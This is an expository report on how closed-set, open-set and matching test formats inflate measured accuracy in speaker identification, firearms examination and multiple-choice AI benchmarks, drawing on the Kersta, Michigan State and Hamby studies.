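# How Test Format and the Choice of Candidates Inflate Accuracy in Speaker Identification and AI Benchmarks

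## Kinds of identification test and what their scores mean

An identification test measures how well a person or a machine can tell which of several known sources an unknown sample came from. In speaker identification, the sample is a recording of speech and the sources are people. Investigators use it to try to identify people who make threatening phone calls, and banks and border agencies use it to check voices against a list. AI developers run similarly structured tests when they give a language model questions with four possible answers and count how often it picks the right one.

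Researchers in both fields usually report a result as a single percentage, which depends partly on the test-taker's skill and partly on how the test was built. The *format effect* is the part of a score difference that comes from the test's form alone, with the material and the test-taker held fixed. Authors do not agree on the few terms needed to trace it.

### One threat, four tests

Suppose a man leaves a threat on an answering machine, and the police later record interviews with four suspects. Rodman, in *Speaker Recognition of Disguised Voices*, describes this as a common situation in law enforcement, where the recording to identify often exists before anyone has collected voices to compare it with. An examiner, who may be a person or a program, looks for a match among the known voices, called the *candidate set*. The police can pose the problem to the examiner in four ways.

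In a same-or-different test, the examiner receives the threat and one interview and decides whether the same person speaks in both. Poza and Begault (2005), in *Voice Identification and Elimination Using Aural-Spectrographic Protocols*, call this an A-B discrimination task and hold that forensic voice comparison is ultimately of this kind, even when there are several known voices. The examiner can declare a match that does not exist, which is a *false identification*, or fail to declare one that does, which is a *missed identification*.

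Or they can hand over all four interviews, tell the examiner that the caller is one of the four, and ask which. This is an *m-way choice*, in which the examiner picks from m candidates (here four) and exactly one is right. It is also a *closed-set test*, because the right candidate is always present and the examiner knows it. The only possible error is picking the wrong person. The examiner can't fail to declare a match, because they have to name somebody, and they can't accuse a suspect in the caller's absence, because the caller is always in the set. *Found a good match* (2018), a study of iris recognition, applies this to a standard biometric measure, the rate at which a system returns an identity for someone who is not in its database. In a closed-set experiment that rate is zero by definition, so a reported zero is no evidence of the examiner's skill.

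If "none of these" is a permitted answer, the same four interviews become an *open-set test*, in which the right candidate may be absent. *Voice Identification Research*, the Michigan State Police report on a large trial of identification from spectrograms (pictures of the sound), labels the three possible errors A, B and C. In Error A, the caller is among the candidates but the examiner picks someone else. In Error B, the caller is present but the examiner fails to recognise him. In Error C, the caller is absent but the examiner picks someone anyway. The closed trials in the same project had only one kind of error, Error D. Errors A and C are both false identifications that put an innocent person under suspicion, but they have different causes. To avoid Error A, the examiner has to tell the suspects apart, while to avoid Error C he has to notice that even the best match is not good enough,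 which a closed-set test never requires.

Lastly, the police can mix all the recordings together and let the examiner sort them by speaker, going back and forth as often as he likes before settling on the best matches. This is called *free comparison*. Shirt (1984), in *An Auditory Speaker-Recognition Experiment*, gave phoneticians and untrained listeners ten four-second speech samples and asked them to pair up the matching voices. One test contained five matching pairs and another contained two. In two further tests, she did not tell the listeners how many pairs there were, or whether there were any.

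In sorting, an examiner can join two recordings that do not belong together or leave apart two that do. The answers also depend on one another. If ten samples are known to form five pairs, one wrong pair means missing at least two correct ones, because each sample in it has been separated from its true partner. A listener who has four pairs right gets the fifth automatically. The open version is harder to score. One of Shirt's tests had no matching pair, and she felt that a listener who reported several pairs should count as more wrong than one who reported a single pair, a difference that is lost when answers are marked only right or wrong.

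### Verification, identification and some treacherous words

Most engineering work on voices deals with *verification*, a narrower task than the one police face. For example, a caller tells the bank that she is a certain account holder, and the system compares her voice with the one stored under that name. *Statistical Techniques for Talker Identification* (1971), from Bell Labs, treats verification as deciding whether a speaker is who he claims to be, and defines identification as assigning an unknown utterance to one person in a given group. The man on the answering machine makes no claim about who he is, so his case calls for identification.

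*Task typology*, a chapter of a 1997 European handbook on spoken-language systems, treats verification as open-set identification with a candidate set of one. It also divides open-set identification into two steps, a closed-set pick and then verification of the winner, and Rodman gives the same account. *Large-scale Speaker Retrieval on Random Speaker Variability Subspace* (2018) describes the pick as scoring the unknown recording against every known speaker and assigning it to the one with the highest score. This rule always produces a winner, however low the highest score is. A closed-set test therefore omits the verification step.

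More recent benchmarks restore the second step, rejecting speakers who are not among the candidates. *VoxWatch* (Peri, Sadjadi and Garcia-Romero, 2023) distinguishes in-set speakers, who are on a watchlist, from out-of-set speakers, who are not. *VoxBlink2* (2024) includes queries from both enrolled and unknown speakers, so a system must recognise the enrolled speakers and reject the others.

Names for the errors vary by author. Malegaonkar and Ariyaeeinia, in *Performance Evaluation in Open-Set Speaker Identification*, use yet another set, and a reader who goes to the originals will need something like this:

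| What happened | Michigan State Police | Poza and Begault | Malegaonkar and Ariyaeeinia | *Task typology* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right candidate present, wrong one picked | Error A (open), Error D (closed) | no separate name | mislabelling | misclassification |
| Match declared where none exists | Error C | false alarm, Type I error | false acceptance | false acceptance |
| Existing match not declared | Error B | miss, Type II error | false rejection | false rejection |

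The term "closed" can be confusing. Poza and Begault recommend voice line-ups that place the suspect's recording among those of other speakers, and they call a line-up closed when the examiner knows how many voices it contains. The examiner may still find no match, so this report classes such a line-up as an open-set test.

The other is "forced choice". Psychologists use it for any m-way choice, because the subject may not answer "I don't know". Critics of Lawrence Kersta's 1962 voiceprint test, in which novices matched spectrograms of single words, used it for a *forced pairwise decision*, a committed judgement of "same" or "different" on one pair at a time. Poza and Begault use the second sense when they write that a forced choice from an open set would have raised Kersta's error rates. A reader who knows the term only from psychology could take that sentence to mean the format that Kersta's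 critics found too easy.

### Similarity scores, thresholds and d'

Most of these decisions are based on a *similarity score*, a number that is higher the more alike two recordings are. A program computes this score, while a human examiner has only an impression of likeness, which the theory also treats as a score. The *decision threshold* is the score above which the examiner declares a match.

Suppose scores for pairs from different speakers average 40, scores for pairs from the same speaker average 60, and each set follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. *Sensitivity*, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Here it is (60 − 40)/10 = 2.

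An examiner who sets the threshold at 50, halfway between the averages, wrongly declares a match for about 16% of non-matching pairs and misses about 16% of matching pairs. A cautious examiner who raises it to 60 cuts false identifications to about 2% but misses half of all true matches. A lax one who lowers it to 45 misses only 7% but declares a match for 31% of the non-matching pairs. All three examiners have the same d', meaning they can tell voices apart equally well, but if a report gave only the rate of false identifications, the cautious examiner would look the most skilled and the lax one the least.

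Poza and Begault describe two unbiased examiners, one who makes 30% errors of each kind and one who makes 5%. On the same bell-curve assumption, the examiners' d' values are about 1.0 and 3.3. Poza and Begault add that d' depends on the recordings as well as the examiner, so a skilled listener with a bad telephone line has a low d'. Moving the threshold at a fixed d' can change the sum of the two error rates, which in the example is 32 percentage points with the threshold at 50 and 52 with it at 60. Their claim that such a shift yields different errors rather than more or fewer is therefore only roughly right. They are still right on the practical point that better recordings or a better examiner can lower both rates at once, while moving the threshold cannot.

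Suppose the four suspects score 46, 43, 38 and 31 against the threat. In a closed-set test, the examiner names the suspect with 46, without applying a threshold. In an open-set test with a threshold of 50, the examiner answers "none of these". Unless the caller is guaranteed to be among the four, as in a closed-set test, "none of these" seems the sounder answer, because 46 is much closer to the average for different speakers than to the average for the same speaker.

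In an open-set test, the rates of all three errors change with the threshold. Malegaonkar and Ariyaeeinia measured this on telephone speech with 142 registered speakers and 141 outsiders. As they raised the threshold, mislabelling and false acceptance fell and false rejection rose. Some of the fall in mislabelling is only a change in how errors are counted. When a system ranks the wrong registered speaker first, a higher threshold can change its answer from the wrong name to "unknown". The true speaker is registered, so the answer is still an error, but it is now counted as a false rejection.

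The two authors propose adding up the three kinds of error and dividing by the number of tests. This gives a single figure for comparing systems, and the threshold can be set where that figure is lowest. In their data, false rejections made up the largest share of the errors at that threshold. But the figure depends on the mix of trials. Slightly more than half of their test recordings came from outsiders, and a different proportion would have given the same system a different total. *Open-set identification*, another chapter of the European handbook, favours reporting the three rates separately because the errors may not do equal harm. This is more useful to anyone judging a published figure, since a reader can add up separate rates but can't recover them from a total.

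### What blind guessing earns

An examiner who guesses without listening to the recordings will still pick the right suspect out of four about a quarter of the time. The accuracy expected from blind guessing is called the *chance level*, and with m candidates it is 1/m. An accuracy of 50% is therefore no better than guessing on a test with two candidates, but it is well above chance on a test with forty, where the chance level is 2.5%.

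The usual correction rests on a simple picture of the test-taker. Say that he knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. His expected score p is then k + (1 − k)/m, and solving for k gives

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

A score of 80% on questions with four options becomes (0.80 − 0.25)/0.75, or 73.3%, when corrected for guessing. The corrected score would be 60% with two options and 77.8% with ten.

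The formula corrects only for blind guessing. A test-taker who can rule out two of the four options on every question he does not know will get half of those questions right, so a score of 80% means he knows 60% of the answers. Errors can also concentrate on one candidate. In one of Shirt's tests, where listeners had to match a voice with one of six others, 29 of the 40 listeners, including the best performers, picked the same wrong voice. Blind guessers would have spread their choices over all six. These listeners were responding to a real likeness, so their errors depended on which *distractors*, or wrong candidates, were presented with the right one.

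Chance levels are harder to work out for the other formats. In a same-or-different test, chance is 50% only if half the pairs match. Ten recordings make 45 possible pairs, and if five of them match, an examiner who can't tell the voices apart can get 40 of the 45 right, or 89%, by always answering "different". If the same examiner has to divide the same recordings into five pairs and does so at random, he can expect to find about 0.6 of the five matches, or 11%. In an open-set test, someone who always answers "none of these" gets a score equal to the share of trials with no match. A published accuracy for any of these formats needs to be accompanied by the share of pairs or trials with no match.

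### A multiple-choice question is a closed-set test

A language model might be asked which planet has the shortest year, with Mercury, Venus, Mars and Jupiter as the options. The question corresponds to the threat in the earlier example, and the four planets correspond to the suspects. The model can rely on exactly one option being right, so its only possible error is picking a wrong one. Many evaluators score language models by the same rule used in closed-set speaker identification. They take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, however low that probability is. The later voiceprint experiments of the 1960s also had this format, and Michigan State Police describes them as a "multiple-choice identification test".

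The same concepts therefore apply to multiple-choice questions. The chance level with four options is 25%. A model that can rule out Jupiter because it is too far from the Sun will beat that level without knowing which planet is right. Adding a "none of the above" option makes the question open-set only if that option is sometimes correct. If it never is, and the model has learned this, the option is just another distractor that the model can easily rule out.

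Whoever designs an identification test, for voices or for AI systems, has these choices to make:

1. What real task the score has to predict, and which conditions of that task the test must reproduce.
2. Whether the test-taker judges items one at a time or may compare them all together.
3. How many candidates there are, and how closely they resemble each other.
4. Whether the right candidate is sometimes absent, and how to count an answer of "undecided".
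5. For an AI system, whether it picks an answer from a list or has to produce one.
6. In a safety evaluation, whether the format makes a system look safer or more dangerous than it is.
7. Which figures to publish along with the score, so that someone else can check it.

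## Match the test to its use, as the voiceprint trials show

The designer of an identification test should first write down the decision that its score will support. For the man on the answering machine, that might be whether a jury should hear that a particular suspect made the call. A detective deciding which of the four suspects to visit first can tolerate many more errors. The designer should then list the conditions under which people make the decision in practice, and mark each one that the test changes.

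Stanford Research Institute's *Summary Review of Procedures for Speaker Recognition* (1970) describes an early experiment that took one such condition from a court case. In 1935 Charles Lindbergh testified that he recognised the defendant's voice as that of his son's kidnapper, which he had heard almost three years before. The psychologist Frances McGehee therefore varied the delay between hearing a voice and identifying it. Her listeners heard a stranger read a paragraph and later tried to pick him out of five readers. 83% succeeded after one day, 69% after two weeks, 35% after three months and 13% after five months, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. Testing only after one day would have produced just the 83% figure, and even her longest delay was far shorter than Lindbergh's.

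The best-known test of voice identification from spectrograms left out most of the conditions of a criminal case, and later researchers added them a few at a time.

### How examiners compare spectrograms

In a spectrogram, time runs from left to right and frequency from bottom to top. Darker spots show where the sound had more energy. The machine of the 1960s recorded a sample and replayed it many times while a filter moved up through the frequencies. A stylus drew one line on each turn of a paper-covered drum, and these closely spaced lines made up the picture.

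Vowels show up on a spectrogram as dark bands called formants, which come from resonances in the speaker's throat and mouth. Examiners compare the frequency, width and slope of these bands, the length of the sounds, and the patterns left by consonants such as "s" and "f". They have to compare the same sounds, which takes more than matching the words. "The" can rhyme with "me" or sound like "thuh", and comparing a spectrogram of one pronunciation with a spectrogram of the other is useless, even though both are labeled "the".

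Nobody says a word in exactly the same way twice, so the method works only if one person's pronunciations differ less from each other than from other people's. Fingerprints are different, although the trade name "Voiceprint" encouraged the comparison. The ridges on a finger stay the same, and a print is hard to match only when it is smeared or incomplete. Stanford Research Institute also points out that engineers designed the spectrograph to show differences between words and did not try to bring out differences between speakers. The institute reproduces two very similar spectrograms of the word "you", from two arbitrarily chosen speakers. An examiner therefore needs to compare many different words.

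### Kersta's 1962 test

Lawrence Kersta of Bell Telephone Laboratories published his voiceprint experiments in *Nature* in 1962. In Poza and Begault's account, high-school girls with no experience matched single words spoken by 12 people, with error rates of 0 to 3%. Kersta claimed that voiceprints were about as accurate as fingerprints. He later sold spectrographs and trained and certified examiners, and in 1966 he became the first person to testify as a voice identification expert.

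His test differs from a criminal case in at least these respects:

| Condition | Criminal case | Kersta's test |
|---|---|---|
| Is the caller among the candidates? | Nobody knows | Yes, and the examiner knows it |
| Words | Parts of running speech | Single words spoken alone |
| Time of recording | Threat first, suspects later | Close together |
| Sound quality | Often a telephone line | Better than in most cases |
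| Other candidates | Suspects, possibly chosen because they sound like the caller | Twelve speakers |
| Way of comparing | Each known voice against the threat | All together, until the best matches emerge |

Each of these differences probably made the test easier. Poza and Begault are referring to the first and last when they argue that forced pairwise decisions from an open set would have raised his error rates. Free comparison helps because examiners can settle a doubtful pair by finding a better match for one of its members. The argument is convincing about the direction of the change, but Poza and Begault don't measure its size.

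Kersta's matching method also suits a closed-set test better than a real case. As Michigan State Police describes it, the examiner looks for similarities between two spectrograms and disregards the differences, assuming they come from one speaker's normal variation. This does little harm if the right speaker is certain to be among the candidates, since the one with the most similarities is a reasonable pick. But when the right speaker may be absent, those differences are the main evidence against the closest match.

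### Two failed replications and a test with strangers

Young and Campbell in 1967, and Stevens, Williams, Carbonell and Woods in 1968, tried to reproduce Kersta's results but found much higher error rates, according to Stanford Research Institute. Both groups used m-way choices, whereas Kersta's first subjects had sorted spectrograms into groups by speaker, so the change of format may explain some of the gap. The observers in the 1968 study also had very little training.

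Stevens and his colleagues ran a test that was more useful for a court than another closed-set test. They gave each observer reference spectrograms of eight "familiar" speakers and then 32 test spectrograms, some of them from other people. The observer had to decide whether each test spectrogram belonged to a familiar speaker.

When four of the 32 spectrograms came from strangers, observers accepted 80% of the familiar speakers as familiar, but also 31% of the strangers. When 16 came from strangers, they accepted 90% of the familiar speakers and 47% of the strangers. Under the previous section's bell-curve assumption, d' is about 1.35 in both versions, so the observers could tell voices apart equally well in each. They were just more willing to accept a match in the second version, when they should have been less willing because strangers were more common.

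The same researchers also ran the test by ear. With four items from strangers, listeners accepted 88% of the familiar speakers and only 6% of the strangers, for a d' of about 2.7. So untrained people did much better listening to the voices than looking at pictures of them.

When observers correctly judged a speaker to be familiar, they mostly named the right one. They might have looked quite competent in a closed-set test, but they would still have accepted between a third and a half of the innocent people whose spectrograms they saw.

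### The Michigan State study

By the late 1960s, courts needed better evidence of how reliable spectrograms were. The jury in the first trial to admit them could not agree on how much weight to give them, and an appeals court reversed Edward Lee King's conviction because the technique lacked sufficient scientific certainty. Oscar Tosi of Michigan State University first checked the technique with nine of Kersta's trainees. In more than 230 tests, they looked for one speaker among 50, using five words, and were wrong 6.3% of the time. Individual error rates ranged from 0 to 14%.

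Tosi then led a much larger study, which the US Department of Justice funded through the Michigan State Police. His team wanted to repeat Kersta's trials and add the conditions that matter in criminal cases. Michigan State Police describes the design in detail.

The team drew 250 speakers at random from about 25,000 male students at the university. All were native speakers of general American English with no speech defects, so the group was fairly homogeneous. Each speaker recorded nine common words ("it", "is", "on", "you", "and", "the", "I", "to" and "me") in two sessions a month apart. He said them in isolation, in a fixed sentence and in various other sentences. The team recorded him both directly and over a telephone line, with and without background noise.

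Twenty-nine examiners, including women aged 17 to 60, male undergraduates and students of criminal justice, worked alone or in teams of two or three. In each trial they compared an unknown speaker's spectrograms with those of 10, 20 or 40 known speakers, without hearing any voices. They spent about 15 minutes per trial on average and had to give a definite answer. A third of the trials were closed. The rest were open, and in half of those the unknown speaker was not among the known ones.

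The study had 34,992 trials in two equal cycles, the first with all nine words and the second with six. In the first cycle, the examiners were right 91.6% of the time. That figure does not show how accurate the method would be in any particular use, though a short summary would quote it. It averages results from easy and hard conditions in proportions that the team chose, and it would have been higher with more closed trials. The team itself remarked that pooling errors in this way gives no specific information.

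It therefore broke the first cycle down into twelve groups. The percentages of wrong answers below come from its tables, though some are calculated from pooled figures. Each closed group had 972 trials, and each open group had 1,944.

| Words | Time between recordings | Closed: % wrong | Open: % wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Same session | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Isolated | One month | 2.5 | 9.6 |
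| Same sentence | Same session | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Same sentence | One month | 9.7 | 14.4 |
| Different sentences | Same session | 7.5 | 12.3 |
| Different sentences | One month | 11.8 | 18.3 |

The top left figure, more exactly 0.51%, comes from the conditions closest to Kersta's, and Tosi's team concluded that it had confirmed his results. The examiners made only five errors in that group, but they had spent a month preparing for exactly this task. Each had practised closed trials with isolated words from a single session, and moved on to harder trials only after getting more than 96% right. The 0.51% therefore shows how well selected examiners can do on a task they were trained for.

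The bottom right figure, 18.26% before rounding, comes from the conditions closest to a police case in which the suspect does not repeat the caller's words. If he does repeat them, the figure is 14.35%. The same examiners produced both the 0.51% and the 18.26%, using the same method on the same 250 speakers.

### Separating the causes

The closed format doesn't explain the whole difference between 0.51% and 18.26%, because the two groups also differed in the delay between recordings and the context of the words. Averaged over all the other conditions, the error rate rose from 5.5% in closed trials to 9.9% in open ones. It rose from 4.8% to 12% when a month separated the recordings. It was 4.2% for words spoken in isolation, 7.6% for words in the same sentence and 13.4% for words in different sentences. On these averages, the format mattered less than either the delay or the context of the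 words.

The number of known speakers had a smaller effect, with error rates of about 7% for ten speakers and 10% for forty. The telephone made no statistically significant difference.

The effect of changing one test condition depends on the others. Starting from the easiest group, opening the test adds about 1 percentage point of error, a month's delay adds 2, and using different sentences adds 7. These add up to 10 points, but the gap between the easiest and hardest groups is almost 18 because the difficulties compound. Starting from the hardest group, closing the test removes 6.4 points, recording everyone in one session removes 6, and using isolated words removes 8.6. A designer who measured the effect of a closed format only on clean, easy recordings would conclude that it hardly matters.

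Even the 6.4 points understate the effect of format, because half of the open trials had no match and examiners did well on those. A fairer comparison uses only the trials in which the unknown speaker was among the candidates, so the only difference is whether examiners knew this. Without that knowledge, their error rate in the hardest conditions more than doubled, from 11.8% in closed trials to 29.0% in open ones.

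The extra errors were missed identifications, which make up 23.7 points of the 29.0%, while wrong picks make up only 5.3. Examiners who could answer "no match" picked the wrong man less than half as often as those who had to name somebody. In the other half of the hardest open trials, where the speaker was absent, they wrongly named someone 7.5% of the time. Over both halves, false identifications were 6.43% and missed ones 11.83%, which add up to the 18.26%.

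Someone deciding whether to believe an expert witness also needs to know what share of declared matches are wrong. In 100 hard trials with the speaker present and 100 without, the examiners would name the right man about 71 times, a wrong man 5 times when the speaker was present, and a wrong man 7 or 8 times when he was absent. Of these roughly 84 identifications, about 13, or 15%, would be false. That percentage depends on the speaker being present in half the trials, a proportion that Tosi chose and that may be far from the true one in police work. It cannot be calculated from a closed-set score, however high the score is.

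The study tested only part of Poza and Begault's argument about Kersta. Even in open trials, where the examiners did not know whether there was a match, they could compare all the known spectrograms. They spread them out, discarded the unlikely ones and laid the rest over the unknown speaker's. How they would have scored on isolated pairs is unknown.

The second cycle shows the risk of running test conditions one after another. With six words instead of nine, the examiners were right 91.2% of the time, almost exactly as before, and errors in the hardest group fell from 18.26% to 14.84%. But by then the examiners had eight months of practice with feedback on their mistakes. Only 15 remained, and the team noted that the bored and unmotivated ones had left. Practice and selection may have hidden a loss of accuracy from using fewer words, and the team warned against concluding that the number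 of words makes no difference. Mixing six-word and nine-word trials from the start would have avoided the problem, but the team had rejected this as impractical.

### Would professionals do better?

Tosi's team argued that a professional examiner would make fewer errors than its recruits. The recruits had rated their confidence in each decision on a four-point scale, and about 60% of the wrong answers had one of the two "uncertain" ratings. The team reasoned that errors would have fallen to about 40% of the observed number if the recruits had been allowed to withhold answers they were uncertain about. Professionals can withhold such answers. The Michigan examiner, for example, could declare a positive identification, a positive elimination, a possible identification, a possible elimination, or no conclusion.

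The team also reasoned that a professional can take as long as he likes, ask for more recordings and listen to the voices. His reputation and another person's liberty depend on his answer, whereas an experimental subject loses nothing by a mistake. The team thought that a handful of suspects would differ from one another about as much as its fairly homogeneous students did.

Poza and Begault call this reasoning the "Tosi Extrapolation" and reject it. They object mainly that the professional decides by his own impression whether the recordings are good enough. Without objective criteria for that decision, experience can't guarantee that he will decline the cases he would have got wrong. They add that real cases have worse recordings and more variable speech than laboratory tests, and that the police may have arrested a suspect because he sounds like the caller. They also doubt that listening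 adds as much as Tosi supposed. An examiner who has already formed an opinion by ear may see what he expects in the spectrogram, so the spectrogram is not an independent check on what he heard.

The examiners' own confidence ratings are useful, since they picked out more than half of the errors. But the calculation leaves out the right answers that examiners would also have withheld. In the hardest open group, removing 60% of the errors leaves about 7 wrong answers in every 100 trials. If examiners were never uncertain when they were right, 8% of the remaining answers would be wrong. If they were uncertain about a third of their right answers, about 12% of the remaining answers would be wrong, and they would have left 38 of the 100 trials undecided. The examiners who gave these ratings had also practised on the same set of speakers for months and regularly learned which answers had been wrong,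 whereas professionals seldom find out.

The Michigan State Police's casework shows how little examiners learn about whether they were right. Of the 673 voices the unit had examined, it identified 105 people, eliminated 172 and gave no definite opinion on the other 396, or 59%. In 30 cases the person identified later confessed or made admissions, and the unit knew of no case in which it had named the wrong person. But a confession usually comes to light when the examiner is right. Most identifications were not followed by a confession, and investigators could not always tell the unit how a case had ended, so an error could easily have gone unnoticed. The record does confirm the first half of Tosi's argument, that professionals often decline to answer. Testing the second half, that the answers they do give are more accurate, requires cases in which someone independently knows who was speaking.

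### The verdicts, and a test for another decision

In 1970, Bolt and five other speech scientists objected to using spectrograms in court before controlled experiments had established how reliable they were. The Michigan study supplied such experiments but did not settle the argument. In 1976 the FBI asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the method, and a committee of eight scientific and legal experts published its report in 1979. Koenig's *Results of the National Academy of Sciences' Study* gives the committee's findings at length.

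The committee found that accuracy varies widely from case to case, depending on the voices, the recording conditions, the equipment, the examiner's skill and what the examiner knows about the case. Researchers had measured error rates for only a few of the many combinations that occur in practice, and the committee did not consider those measurements an adequate basis for courts or legislators to judge the method's reliability. The 0.51% and 18.26% error rates are each sound for the conditions under which they were measured, but the conditions in a new case will usually differ from both.

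Scientists can try to measure the error rate, but the committee called whether that rate is low enough for a given use "a value question". A court must then ask whether an expert can explain the errors and their possible causes to a judge or jury, which the committee thought might be impossible or very costly. The committee took no position for or against using voice identification in court, but it wanted any witness to explain the method's limits. It also recommended a national body to certify examiners and objective standards for testing them.

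According to Koenig, an FBI agent, the bureau compared voices for police forces to guide their investigations but would not testify about the results. This is a sensible way to use a method with an uncertain error rate. A false lead takes up some of the detectives' time, but they can check it against other evidence before anyone goes to trial.

In 2005 Poza and Begault still considered the Academy's statement on error rates accurate. They advised examiners to refuse any client who wanted them to claim a proven error rate for real cases. They also wanted a line-up whenever possible. If an examiner had compared only the suspect with the caller, the result should count as "investigational" and play no part in a prosecution.

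They propose a different test for a defence lawyer who wants to know whether his client can be ruled out. A line-up doesn't guard against bias here, because an examiner who wants to please the lawyer can reject every voice in it. In the proposed test, the examiner plays the client one phrase of the threat at a time and coaches him to repeat it with the same speed, intonation and emphasis, while staying within his normal way of speaking. If the two voices show compelling similarities, or lack consistent differences, the examiner can't eliminate the client and the procedure ends.

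If they differ consistently, the client returns about a week later and reads the same phrases from a transcript. The examiner compares his two performances to see how much his voice varies. If he sounds much the same both times, and unlike the caller, that is some evidence in his favour. If his voice varies a lot, the result is inconclusive.

This procedure makes the known recording as similar to the threat as possible. That would be unfair to the suspect in a test meant to identify him, but in a test meant to rule him out, it makes elimination harder, so any remaining differences carry more weight. For that reason Poza and Begault allow only two conclusions, elimination or no elimination, and never an identification. The procedure also depends on a cooperative client, and they tell the examiner to stop if the client seems unable or unwilling to repeat the phrases properly. They report no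 error rate for it, so a court would have to judge it by its reasoning and the recordings.

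## Judge items one at a time or together

Critics of Kersta's voiceprint test argued that letting examiners compare voiceprints freely had lowered its error rate, but they did not measure by how much. The effect is easy to calculate for an examiner of known skill.

### How one item helps to settle another

Suppose a victim receives two threatening calls, X and Y, and the police have two suspects, Adams and Baker. Adams made call X and Baker made call Y. Similarity scores average 0 for recordings of different speakers and 3 for recordings of the same speaker, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Sensitivity (d') is therefore 3, and the threshold halfway between the averages is 1.5.

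Call X scores only 1.2 against Adams, which is below the threshold, so an examiner who receives this pair alone answers "different" and misses a true match. If he also has Baker's interview, knows that one of the two men made the call, and gets a score of 0.4 for Baker, he correctly names Adams, because the right candidate now only has to score higher than the other.

If Baker's score against call X were 1.4 instead, an examiner who picked the higher score would name the wrong man. But if he also had call Y, which scores 3.6 against Baker and 0.3 against Adams, and knew that each suspect made one call, he could compare the two possible assignments. Giving X to Adams and Y to Baker yields a total of 1.2 + 3.6 = 4.8, while the opposite assignment yields 1.4 + 0.3 = 1.7. The strong evidence about Y would lead him to assign X correctly to Adams.

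Sorting also helps because the answers have to be consistent. If two recordings come from one speaker, a third must match both of them or neither. An examiner who judges each of the 45 pairs among ten recordings separately could give about 35 trillion patterns of answers, but only 115,975 of them describe a possible way to sort the recordings by speaker. If he knows that the recordings form five pairs, as the listeners did in one of Shirt's tests, only 945 remain. Once he settles one pair, 105 remain, then 15 after a second pair and 3 after a third.

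### The same examiner in different formats

In a same-or-different test, the examiner errs when a matching pair scores below the threshold of 1.5 or a non-matching pair scores above it. The average score for each type of pair is 1.5 standard deviations from the threshold, so his error rate is Φ(−1.5) = 6.7%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

When he chooses between two candidates, he errs only if the wrong one outscores the right one. The right candidate's score minus the wrong one's averages 3, with variance 1 + 1 = 2 and so a standard deviation of √2. This difference falls below zero with probability Φ(−3/√2) = 1.7%.

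When he matches two unknowns to two knowns, he compares the total for the right assignment with the total for the wrong one. The difference averages 6. It combines four scores, so its variance is 4 and its standard deviation is 2, which gives an error rate of Φ(−6/2) = Φ(−3) = 0.13%.

| Task | Scores behind the decision | Distance from an error, in standard deviations | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
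| One pair, same or different | 1 | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| One unknown, two candidates | 2 | 2.12 | 1.7% |
| Two unknowns, two candidates, one each | 4 | 3 | 0.13% |

From each row to the next, the number of scores doubles and the distance is multiplied by √2. The examiner's ability to tell voices apart is the same in every row, yet his error rate in the last row is about a fiftieth of his rate in the first.

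These figures assume that half the pairs in the same-or-different test match, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand in the other two tasks. They also assume independent scores, which is less realistic because a bad recording of call X could lower its scores against both suspects. That hurts an examiner who relies on a fixed threshold, but not one who only picks the higher score. If the two scores for call X have a correlation of 0.5, the error rate for the two-way choice falls from 1.7% to 0.13%, so assuming independence can understate the benefit of choosing between the suspects.

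A closed set is not easier at every size. With ten candidates, the right one must beat nine rivals, and the probability that it does is

∫ φ(x − 3) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 0.90,

where φ is the height of the bell curve at each point. The error rate is about 10%, worse than the 6.7% for a single same-or-different decision. On these assumptions the two formats cross between six candidates (6.5%) and seven (7.4%).

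The two percentages measure performance on different tasks, though. An examiner who judges the same ten candidates one at a time, with a threshold of 1.5, gets all ten decisions right only half the time. The best threshold, about 2.15, raises this to 70%, compared with 90% for an examiner who can pick the highest score. If there are also ten unknowns, one for each candidate, matching them as a set assigns at most about 3% of them to the wrong candidate.

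### Bullets from ten barrels

Firearms examiners have relied on matching tests like this to show how accurate they are. The tool that cuts the spiral grooves in a gun barrel leaves small imperfections, which scratch each bullet fired. Examiners compare a questioned bullet with a test bullet from a known gun side by side under a microscope and decide whether the scratches agree.

*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), reviewed the evidence for this method. Many of the studies had a "set-to-set" design, in which examiners receive a set of unknown bullets or cartridge cases and assign them to a set of knowns. In four of these studies, every unknown had a match among the knowns.

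David Brundage published the first well-known study of this kind in 1998. He used ten Ruger pistol barrels that the factory had rifled one after another with the same tool. Each participant received 20 known bullets, two from each barrel, and 15 unknowns (Miller, 2000). Thirty examiners gave 450 answers, none of them wrong and only one undecided. OSAC's *Response to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2016), written by a committee made up mostly of working firearms examiners, gives these counts. PCAST reports 20 unknowns and 15 knowns, apparently having swapped the two sets.

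James Hamby then sent Brundage's test around the world. By 2009, 507 people had taken it, including Brundage's thirty. They assigned none of the 7,605 unknown bullets to the wrong barrel, though they judged 8 unsuitable or left them unmatched. *A Worldwide Study of Bullets Fired From 10 Consecutively Rifled 9MM RUGER* (Hamby, Brundage and colleagues, 2018) brings the total to 697 participants and 10,455 bullets, still with 8 undecided and no errors. Two trainees accounted for 5 of the 8.

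Thomas Fadul and colleagues in Miami-Dade used cartridge cases instead of bullets, and ten consecutively made pistol slides (the moving upper part of the pistol) instead of barrels. Their 217 examiners gave 3,255 answers, of which 14 were undecided and 2 were wrong. In a second phase, after the team had fired each gun a thousand times, 114 examiners gave 570 answers, of which 5 were undecided and 1 was wrong. In the fourth study, by Stroman, 25 examiners each assigned three cartridge cases to three pistols and made no errors.

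The true error rate can be above zero even when a study finds no errors. Hamby and colleagues estimate it with a Bayesian model that allows for correlation between one examiner's answers, since an examiner who gets one bullet wrong may well get another wrong too. They could not tell from their data how strong this correlation is, so they prefer the estimate that assumes it is high. Under that assumption, the average error rate is an estimated 0.053%, with a 95% probability that it is below about 0.16%.

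That is a reasonable way to handle a small number of errors, but the estimate still applies only when the correct barrel is among the choices. Another thousand participants would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how often examiners match a bullet from an eleventh barrel to one of the ten. Hamby and colleagues accept the criticism, writing that including bullets from other barrels could raise the estimated error rate and that they are running a redesigned test.

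### PCAST's objection

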